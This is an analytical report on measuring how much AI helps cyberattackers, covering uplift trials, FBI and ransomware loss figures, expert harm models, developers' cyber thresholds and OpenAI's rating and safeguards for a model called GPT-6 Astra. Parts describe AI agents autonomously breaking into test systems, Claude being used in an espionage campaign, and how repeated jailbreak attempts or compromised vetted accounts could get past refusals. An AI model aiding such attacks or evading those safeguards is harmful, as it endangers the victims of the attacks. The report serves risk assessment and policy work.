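Perhaps the 2025 models could have solved some of the challenges if RAND had run them as agents. If so, the trial underestimated what an attacker could do at the time. At least one group of attackers, GTG-1002, was already using AI this way, having Claude run much of its espionage campaign.

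The follow-up also had a different design. It had no new participants and no control group, so it tested models against the baseline of the earlier trial. It reports no novice trying to finish a chain with Claude Code, and a real beginner might fail to install the tool, give it the wrong target or stop when it hangs. Still, almost nobody succeeded in the earlier trial, while the models completed every challenge in the follow-up. That difference is far too large for sampling error to explain, and the remaining obstacles are the kind that a chatbot can help with.

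The times and costs are less certain than the successes. In one case, a model found and used the progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues present this as a danger, since an agent could exploit a system that its owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in. The leftover progress also gave at least one run an advantage that RAND's volunteers didn't have.

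Malware counts don't show this change. Kaspersky's daily total rose by 7% in the year to October 2025, when RAND's trial was already under way, and the next annual figure will cover the months in which agents overtook the volunteers. That figure probably won't reflect the change either, because an agent that writes its own scripts as it works leaves few new files to collect. However, the follow-up measures what people could do and doesn't show how many criminals had started doing it.

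### Penetration testers with an agent

A later trial did give people an agent. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated network, and experts checked each weakness they reported.

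| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 20 | 20 | |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Reached internal machines | 13 | 3 | no |

All 40 people got into the outer, internet-facing part of the network, but 4.3 times as many reached the internal machines with AI as without it (95% interval roughly 1.5 to 13, ignoring the pairing). The person with AI also scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The effect was so large that a quarter of RAND's sample size was enough to detect it. Using the model cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5% of their pay.

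AI didn't replace skill altogether. Someone working without it got the highest score, 158. Two people without AI got inside through the network's gateway, which nobody with AI managed to do. Of the 13 who got inside with AI, 12 entered through the same application, so defenders might have stopped most of them by fixing it.

The agent's own run shows how counts can mislead. It produced more valid findings and scored higher than the average participant in either group, but it spent its time on one website and never reached an internal machine. Ranking by number of findings would make it look like a better attacker than most of the people who did reach one.

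Yu and colleagues take the agent's failure as evidence that people and models can achieve more together. One run can't establish this, because an agent with the same 65% chance of getting inside as the people who used it would still fail 35% of the time. The records of individual sessions are better evidence. One participant redirected the agent from the website where it had stalled to the vulnerable application, and the agent got further into the network. Another rejected the agent's conclusion that it had run out of options, and the agent then found a way in. A third participant accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

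This trial doesn't contradict RAND's null result. Its participants had penetration testing experience, they used an agent instead of a chatbot, and the model was newer. Any of these differences could explain the larger effect, and novices might have gained less from the same tool.

EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) tested a narrower task, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and found that novices with AI understood programs as well as experts did. AI helped least with finding vulnerabilities, because it raised false alarms that misled people. The study predates the surge in flaws found by models.

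### Volunteers, missing defenders and old models

Participants in a hacking challenge can keep looking for a way in because they know someone put one there. A company's network may have no weakness that the attacker can use. A criminal can then try another company, an option that volunteers in a trial don't have.

Volunteers also differ from criminals in ways that could raise or lower the measured uplift. A criminal may already own attack tools and have friends to ask, which leaves less for AI to add. But a criminal can also spend months learning to get the most out of a model, and has far more to gain than the $150 that Yu and colleagues paid. Volunteers don't have to fear arrest, either. In that trial, 15 of the 20 people with AI strayed into systems they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without. In a real attack, such carelessness could alert somebody.

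The most serious omission from RAND's studies is defenders. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests probably need people who can detect and respond to an intruder, although such tests cost much more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. AI would also help the defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 58 people on defensive tasks and found that with AI they raised fewer false alarms when looking for phishing and missed fewer attacks when looking for intrusions. Suppose AI triples the number of intruders who get into a network, but also lets the security team stop two thirds of those who would otherwise have done damage. A trial without defenders would report an uplift of 3, even though the number of damaging attacks stayed the same.

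Models also improve faster than researchers can run trials. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber tasks leading models could complete reliably were doubling in length every 4.7 months, measured by how long they would take a human expert (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At that rate, task length would have more than tripled between the start of RAND's trial and the publication of its results on 28 May 2026. Newer models have since beaten the trend.

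*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials and describes some emerging remedies, including shared libraries of standard tasks. With standard tasks, researchers can cheaply test new models against an existing human baseline, as RAND did. But once an agent solves every task for less than $20, researchers can't use those tasks to tell whether the next agent is better. They need new tasks, and have to recruit people again to find out how hard those are without AI.

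## Losses: crime statistics and models of expected harm

Unlike trials and cyber ranges, which show what people and models can do to a test network, loss statistics record what crime has cost real victims. The best-known series comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people and companies, mostly American, report online crime to the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses for 2025 at $20.9 billion, twice the 2022 figure. Losses grew faster in the two years before ChatGPT than in the three years after it, so the growth since 2022 is weak evidence that AI contributed.

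### Reported losses before and after ChatGPT

| Year | Losses reported to IC3 | Change on previous year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2015 | about $1 billion | |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Whether AI appears to have raised or lowered losses depends on the baseline. If losses had kept growing at their average rate from 2015 to 2022, nearly 40% a year, they would have reached about $28 billion in 2025, a third more than victims reported. If they had kept rising by $3 billion a year, as they did from 2020 to 2022, they would have reached $19.5 billion. Reported losses were 7% higher than that. Neither baseline is clearly better. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* notes that reports of internet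 fraud spiked during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the years just before ChatGPT's release were unusual.

Most of these losses have little to do with breaking into computers. Fraud made up 85% of losses in 2025, and investment scams alone account for about half of the growth since 2023. The FBI groups botnets, data breaches, malware, ransomware and SIM swaps (hijacked phone numbers) as "cyber threats". Their combined losses fell from $666 million in 2023 to $414 million in 2024, then rose to $518 million in 2025. That is 22% lower than in 2023, while total losses rose by 67%. But the FBI has a separate category for breaches of personal data, where losses rose from $744 million to $1.3 billion over the same two years. With that category included, cyber losses rose by 30%.

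The figures for phishing and spoofing show how far a count and a loss can diverge:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Loss per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |

Complaints fell by 36% while losses rose more than elevenfold. More persuasive, better targeted messages, which AI is good at writing, would produce this pattern, but so would a few very large thefts or a change in how people classify their complaints. Business email compromise, which has its own category and costs far more, grew by only 3% over the same two years.

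### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI also marks complaints that contain information about AI. In 2025, it received 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. Business email compromise involving AI accounted for $30 million, about 1% of all losses from that crime, and the 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI reported no losses.

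These figures depend on what victims notice. The FBI points out that all investment scams together cost more than $8 billion, and takes the gap between that total and the losses reported as involving AI as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most of the scams used no AI. Victims can also suspect AI where there was none. Even a perfect record of losses from crimes involving AI would include money that the criminals would have stolen without it.

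Many victims never report anything. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes how the Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for this, estimating true losses at $148.2 billion, including $80.7 billion involving cryptocurrency and $6.3 billion involving AI. Each number is about 7.1 times the corresponding FBI figure, so the federation appears to have applied one multiplier throughout. The estimate may give a better idea of the total, but it adds no information about the trend or AI's share.

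A constant multiplier also hides changes in reporting. If victims reported $1 of every $7.10 lost last year and $1 of every $6 lost this year, recorded losses would rise by 18% even if actual losses did not change.

### Ransom payments

Ransom payments leave a record that doesn't depend on victims coming forward. Gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, and anyone can read the ledger of bitcoin transactions. The company Chainalysis identifies addresses belonging to gangs and adds up the payments they receive. Its report *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) gives a total of $820 million for 2025. That is 8% less than in 2024, although gangs claimed 50% more victims.

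The reported fall is probably due to delay, since Chainalysis keeps identifying addresses for years and its totals grow after publication. The table also includes figures from its earlier annual reports. The later estimates date from 2024 for the first three years, 2025 for the fourth and 2026 for the fifth.

| Year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | $350 million | $905 million |
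| 2021 | $602 million | $983 million |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | |

The 8% fall comes from comparing a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. Comparing the two years' first estimates gives a 1% rise. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that firms of this kind report only what they can establish with more than 99% accuracy, so even that total may be too low.

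Ransomware payments have not risen steadily as AI models have improved. By the later estimates, they more than doubled in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, then fell 29% in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the 2025 figure is still somewhat below those for 2020 and 2021.

Cryptocurrency prices can also change the total. Ransomware payments are still made mainly in bitcoin, according to Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. If a gang collects five bitcoins in each of two successive years and the price doubles, its income in dollars doubles although it has done nothing new. But a gang that bases its demand on what the victim can afford would ask for fewer coins, so the effect depends on how gangs set their demands.

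Victims have also become less willing to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that 78.9% paid in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. If these are shares of claimed victims, the number who paid fell by about a third in 2025, and the average payment rose by roughly 36%. The median payment rose much more, by 368% to almost $60,000, which suggests that many small payments disappeared. Observers disagree about why. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes the higher median to gangs concentrating on larger victims, while Corsin Camichel, whose site eCrime.ch counted the claimed victims, sees gangs moving towards small and medium-sized companies.

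The 50% rise in claimed victims is uncertain because it comes from leak sites, where gangs name companies they say they have attacked. Arete, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites.

Chainalysis attributes the weak ransom payments to better incident response, regulators' scrutiny and police action. If so, AI could have helped gangs attack more companies while better defences kept the gangs' income flat. But a company that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of production. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 did an estimated £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) of economic damage, three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. The FBI, meanwhile, recorded only $32 million in ransomware losses. Its figure normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside help, and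 some victims report no amount.

The clearest possible sign of AI in Chainalysis's report is a fall in the price of access to hacked networks, which some criminals sell to ransomware gangs. Darkweb IQ, which monitors this trade, found that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. It attributes the fall to AI-assisted tools, other automation and a glut of stolen passwords. However, much of the cheap access is of limited use, and full control of a company's network still sells at a premium. The average could therefore have fallen because sellers are offering less useful access, even if good access costs as much as before.

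### When a few answers make up the total

Surveys could in principle find victims who never complain to the FBI, but they estimate total losses badly, as Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). A survey of 1,000 people that stands for 200 million adults multiplies every answer by 200,000. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate, whether or not the claim is true. Exaggerated answers don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss.

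Survey estimates of losses can be badly wrong even when everyone answers honestly, because a small number of victims suffer most of the losses. Suppose that in a country of 200 million adults, one in 5,000 loses $50,000 each year and nobody else loses anything. The true total is $2 billion. About 82% of surveys of 1,000 adults would include no victims and estimate the losses at zero, and 16% would include exactly one and estimate them at $10 billion. Surveys in successive years could easily show losses rising from zero to $10 billion when nothing had changed.

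The FBI's totals add up complaints without extrapolating, so one false claim distorts them less than it would a survey estimate. A few large losses can still dominate a category. Reported malware losses rose from $1.4 million in 2024 to $19.4 million in 2025, but $10.7 million of the 2025 total came from people in their fifties, who filed only 93 of the 893 complaints. Multiplying that $10.7 million by seven to correct for under-reporting would produce an estimate of about $75 million from 93 complaints, or perhaps from just one of them.

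Leaving out the most extreme answers makes a survey's estimate more stable, but it also removes real disasters. A British estimate that dropped the largest loss of 2025 would omit Jaguar Land Rover. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Ross Anderson and colleagues estimated each type of crime separately, distinguished victims' direct losses from indirect costs and spending on defence, and declined to combine everything into one total. In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (2021), Daniel Woods, Tyler Moore and Andrew Simpson inferred losses from the prices that 26 insurers charged. Insurers lose money if they badly underestimate losses, so they have a reason to be careful that survey respondents lack. But premiums also cover profit and overheads, and they don't reflect losses that no policy covers.

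These remedies improve the estimate of what crime costs. They don't supply the figure for a world without AI.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

The alternative is to estimate harm with and without AI. Murray and colleagues did this in December 2025 for nine kinds of attack, using estimates of attackers, attempts, probability of success and damage. They ranked attackers from OC1, an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend, to OC5, the top cyber unit of a leading state. The table shows how the estimates changed from the baseline when attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025.

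| Scenario | Attacker | Expected harm | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by phishing | OC1 | Up the most | Up |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Up | No improvement |
| Stealing and selling access | OC2 | Up | Up |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Up | Up |
| Ransomware against a small company | OC3 | Up | Up |
| Ransomware against a large company | OC3 | Down | Up |
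| Sabotage of a smaller power utility | OC4 | Up | Up |
| Sabotage of a large power utility | OC4 | Up | Up |
| Espionage with polymorphic malware | OC5 | Down | No improvement |

Each modelled attack consists of steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into the network, moving between computers and encrypting files. The attacker has to complete every step, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for the steps. Small gains therefore multiply, as they do on a cyber range. Raising the chance of completing each of six steps from 60% to 70% makes the whole attack about 2.5 times as likely to succeed, which is an efficacy uplift of 2.5.

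A panel of cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 people, and nine accepted. Each expert saw hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated how the attack would change if attackers had a model that could solve them. This required 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their reasons online and made the estimates again.

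Repeating this for the other scenarios would have taken too long, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The findings for eight of the nine scenarios therefore depend on a language model's estimates of how much language models help attackers.

To combine the estimates, the researchers used Monte Carlo sampling, which means making repeated random draws:

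1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for each factor from that expert's range.
3. Multiply the values to get one possible figure for annual harm.
4. Repeat many times, then compare the averages with and without AI.

Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert preserves differences in outlook. An expert who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect each attack to succeed more often, and mixing that expert's answers with a sceptic's would hide how much the two disagree.

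### What the model found

AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm was even higher in a second set of estimates, which assumed a future model that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks.

The number of attacks generally rose, most of all in invoice fraud and data theft. In data theft, AI increased the number of attacks without making each one more likely to succeed. That uplift would show up in an accurate count of attempted attacks. By contrast, ransomware attacks against large companies became more likely to succeed, but their expected harm fell, partly because the simulated experts expected AI to reduce the ransoms paid.

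The factor that contributed most to the results varied from scenario to scenario, but it was never attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought that fear of the police or lack of infrastructure would hold criminals back. Because the factors multiply, the researchers measured each one's contribution by comparing the logarithms of the changes. If AI doubles the number of attackers, quadruples the probability of success and changes nothing else, harm rises eightfold. On a logarithmic scale, the number of attackers accounts for a third of that rise (ln 2 ÷ ln 8) and the probability of success for two thirds.

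The model's results gave little support to the idea that AI lets ransomware gangs move up to bigger companies. There was some sign of a similar shift in sabotage, where the number of attackers targeting large utilities grew more than the number targeting small ones.

In the espionage scenario, both the number of attacks and the expected harm fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would mislead skilled spies or slow them down. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues trace part of the fall to the simulated experts' habit of giving narrower ranges than the baseline had. Their method for quantities shows how this can happen:

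**Average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6**

Suppose the baseline has a best guess of two attacks a year and a range from one to 30, which gives an average of 6.5. A simulated expert then decides that AI would raise the best guess to three, with a range from two to five, which gives an average of 3.2. The expert expects more attacks, but the average in the model falls by half.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% too low, the estimate of harm is too low by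 a factor of 37.

More than three quarters of the random draws fell below the human experts' average for total harm. This is Florêncio and Herley's problem again, with nine respondents instead of 1,000. If eight experts think AI doubles the harm and the ninth thinks it multiplies the harm by 100, the average is about 13, and the ninth expert's answer accounts for 86% of it.

### Can benchmark scores support the estimates?

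Murray and colleagues tied every estimate to one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid rewards for. This lets anyone update the estimates when a new model's scores come out, but nobody has data linking a score on either benchmark to the success of real attacks.

The link is weakest for invoice fraud by phishing, where AI raised expected harm the most in the model. This fraud depends on persuading people, which neither benchmark tests, so the phishing trials described earlier would be better evidence. For ransomware, the experts pointed to obstacles that hacking puzzles don't measure, such as the one-bitcoin deposit that the gang LockBit demanded from people who wanted to join its programme. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom.

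The researchers made some strong assumptions to turn a score into a level of ability. They ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, largely with the help of language models, and assumed that a model able to solve one task could solve all the easier ones. The best model for which they had results had found the flaws in tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. Because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, though it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. Under this method, a model that solved only tasks 29, 35 and 41 would get the same rating as one that solved only the 14 easiest.

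The researchers also seem to have made a mistake in applying the rule to the human panel. The experts had considered only five of the tasks, so the researchers looked for the hardest of those five at or below rank 14. They chose one they describe as number 13, but their own list puts it at 16. The next-hardest of the five was number 3. The human estimates for 2025's AI may therefore assume a more capable model than the rule allows.

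Some of the answers are also doubtful. One expert gave the same estimates for every level of difficulty, and another's estimate for an attacker with AI was a third of the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could solve harder tasks, although the instructions stated that it could solve all the easier ones too.

The harm model also assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards and that defenders don't respond. The share of ransom victims who paid fell by more than half in a year, which shows how much the second assumption can matter. The estimates for 2025's AI are also out of date, because AI models that complete AISI's hardest cyber range are probably closer to the researchers' hypothetical future model than to the AI they called current.

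Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities. Even those uses may be premature, because if narrow ranges can turn a rise into a fall in one scenario, they can also change how the others rank.

The model's structure is more useful than its numbers because it lets people replace guesses with measurements. For example, the trial of penetration testers could inform the estimate for moving through a network, at least for attackers of similar skill. No trial can do the same for a state's best spies, so estimates for them will have to rely on judgement.

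Loss statistics offer a rough check on models of expected harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) suggest reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no effect. The FBI's figure for ransomware losses fell by 79% in 2024 and then rose 2.6-fold in 2025. A tenfold rise would stand out against swings of that size, but a doubling would not.

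## Cyber thresholds in AI safety frameworks

AI developers have to decide how to release a model before it can cause any financial losses. The largest developers make this decision under safety frameworks, which are company policies that describe dangerous levels of ability and what the company will do when a model reaches one. The cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Amazon depend on what a model can do, whom it would help or how much harm it could add. None of these thresholds uses a count of malware files, phishing sites or vulnerabilities.

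### What triggers each threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that all four companies belong to, has collected its members' thresholds. The table lists them in paraphrase, with Meta's included for contrast. A "hardened" target is one whose owner has installed the latest fixes and added extra protections.

| Developer and level | What triggers it | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Ability |
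| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift and expected harm |
| Anthropic, Cyber operations | Significantly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Ability and uplift |
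| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled attacker material uplift, enough to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | Uplift to a type of attacker |
| Meta | Leads to one of three outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company | Outcome |

Companies revise these frameworks, so the wording given here may change. When a model crosses a threshold, the company has to test it further, add safeguards or restrict its development or release. The evidence that a model has crossed a threshold comes mainly from tests of the model, and experts interpret the results.

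Records of real attacks do play a part earlier, when a company decides what to test. The Forum recommends starting from past disasters such as NotPetya and from investigators' reports on how intruders currently get in. The company can then look for the steps that hold attackers back and test whether the model helps with them.

Most of these thresholds concern rare, severe attacks, although fraud causes most of the losses reported to the FBI. Meta is an exception, since one of its three outcomes is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. Microsoft rates help with simple phishing as Medium, its second-lowest level. A model could therefore double ordinary invoice fraud without crossing most companies' thresholds. The focus on severe attacks is partly deliberate, because the frameworks exist to prevent extreme harm. But the Forum acknowledges that its members haven't settled how to treat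 uplift that is small for each attacker but large across thousands of novices.

The thresholds also barely cover the most skilled attackers. According to the Forum, frameworks generally focus on people with limited expertise, even though state-backed groups may be able to do the most harm.

### The EU's code of practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have legal duties under the EU's AI Act, and they can show they comply by signing its code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code's safety and security chapter lists cyber offence as one of four risks these developers must assess. This risk includes both lower barriers for attackers and greater damage from their operations.

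The code sets no numerical cyber threshold. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what models can do. The tiers may also include estimates of risk. Signatories also have to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but they can do so in words. The EU's approach is therefore close to the companies' own, except that a regulator can ask to see the reasoning.

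California's SB-53 similarly requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates it. It is still legally unclear what would count as a violation, and the wording of the thresholds adds to the uncertainty.

### How much uplift is "material"?

Amazon's threshold requires "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, but doesn't quantify it. Making an attacker 10% faster might be immaterial and making them ten times faster surely isn't, but Amazon doesn't specify where between the two the threshold lies. Anthropic's "significantly" and Microsoft's "meaningful" are no more precise, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that the industry should agree on what "significant" means.

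The December 2025 review that quotes Amazon's wording, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The reviewers found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

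The reviewers were from SaferAI, which builds the kind of risk model that a numerical threshold would need, so they have a stake in the answer. They graded documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than its documents suggest. But readers can easily check the main finding by reading the thresholds.

Comparing a model with existing tools is also difficult because the baseline moves with every release. Suppose a company treats any increase in attackers' success below 25% as immaterial, and each new model raises success by 10% over the best public tools. After ten releases, attackers succeed about 2.6 times as often (1.1^10), yet no release has crossed the threshold. The reviewers raise a similar concern about companies that measure risk relative to competitors, since this could weaken standards across the industry. A fixed baseline, such as attackers' success without any AI, would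 avoid this problem, though it would be harder to estimate each year.

### How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated "Critical"

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra shows how a threshold based on ability works. OpenAI had kept its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, reporting that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Yet Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Sol finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in several real systems. The difference between High and Critical therefore depended heavily on the words "many" and "hardened".

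On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI gave the final rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

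Acting on "cannot rule out" was sensible. It takes much less evidence to show that a model might be dangerous than to show that it is. A mistaken pause delays work by a few weeks, whereas wrongly carrying on could have let a dangerous model operate inside the company without enough protection.

#### The benchmarks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes six automated tests that OpenAI ran and three sets of tests that Irregular ran. The table shows three of OpenAI's and one of Irregular's:

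| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into attacks | | 100% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what 262 compiled programs do, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 targets modelled on parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (run by Irregular) | Attack real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

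A score of 100% on ExploitBench is weak evidence that a model can exploit flaws reliably. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if one succeeds. A model that succeeded in only 40% of its attempts would still succeed at least once in five tries 92% of the time. This scoring makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying.

Astra may also have seen some answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different known flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, with far fewer tokens. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported, which is stronger evidence because Astra couldn't have learned them in training.

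These scores are also counts, but unlike a count of malware, they use a fixed number of tasks and have a baseline from the older model on the same tasks. Without those conditions, they become unreliable too. Irregular had earlier reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. Astra solved 86 of 226, a success rate almost four times as high, but on the same set of challenges Astra's rate was 2.5 times Sol's.

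The difficulty labels also need caution, because the challenges people expect to be hard are evidently not always hard for a model. Irregular found that Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones, while Astra solved 63% of the Easy and 39% of the Hard. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

#### The tests by experts

OpenAI's own security experts produced the evidence closest to its definition. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a target and ordinary research tools, and could not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

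Astra broke out of a widely used browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Its first success took 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI's definition requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", but its published evidence covers only one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This may be compatible with OpenAI's results, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and a large team of assistants, while Irregular's tests had no internet connection. The two groups may also have defined "hardened" differently. Still, OpenAI had to use judgement to conclude that its published evidence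 satisfied "many". Astra has since completed AISI's Zero Energy range without help, which gives that judgement some outside support.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same Critical rating when it released them on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Critical is the top level, so the rating can't show whether the newer models are more dangerous. However, completing Zero Energy costs less with GPT-6.2 Astra, which shows a change within that level.

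### The safeguards that followed

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating, but the rating required the company to add safeguards first. During development, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, isolated its test environments and monitored everything Astra did with tools. For the public version, it trained the model to refuse more requests and added systems that watch for misuse and can block an answer.

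Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests on a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and with an 8.5% failure rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past the monitoring without losing the account, so the refusal rate alone isn't enough to judge how well the whole system works.

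What Astra will do depends greatly on who is using it. In OpenAI's tests, under the standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access. A criminal who took over a defender's account could therefore get far more help than one with an ordinary account, and OpenAI includes compromised accounts among the threats it plans for. The company restricted access further for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it announced in November and at first offered only to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

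The rating ignores these differences because it describes what the model can do without such restrictions. This is the right way to decide which safeguards a model needs, but it means that "Critical" refers to potential uplift. The uplift attackers actually get could be much smaller.

OpenAI considers harm and cost only after the rating, when it designs the safeguards. It considers attacks such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, sabotage of critical infrastructure and a break-in at financial institutions that does billions of dollars of damage. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. It then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and publishes no figure for the risk that remains. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final decision, so outsiders have to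 trust its judgement at each step.

### What capability tests leave out

A test of ability shows what an attacker could do with a model, but not whether any attacker will do it. This is the main objection Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) raise in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates its frequency and consequences. In their view, a benchmark identifies the hazard and supplies only part of the frequency estimate.

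An AI tool's effect also depends on whether attackers adopt it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, list four things that would persuade attackers to do so: lower costs, the ability to attack more victims at once, ease of use and a better chance of evading defences. If attackers do adopt the tool, the consequences depend on who they are, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people can take part.

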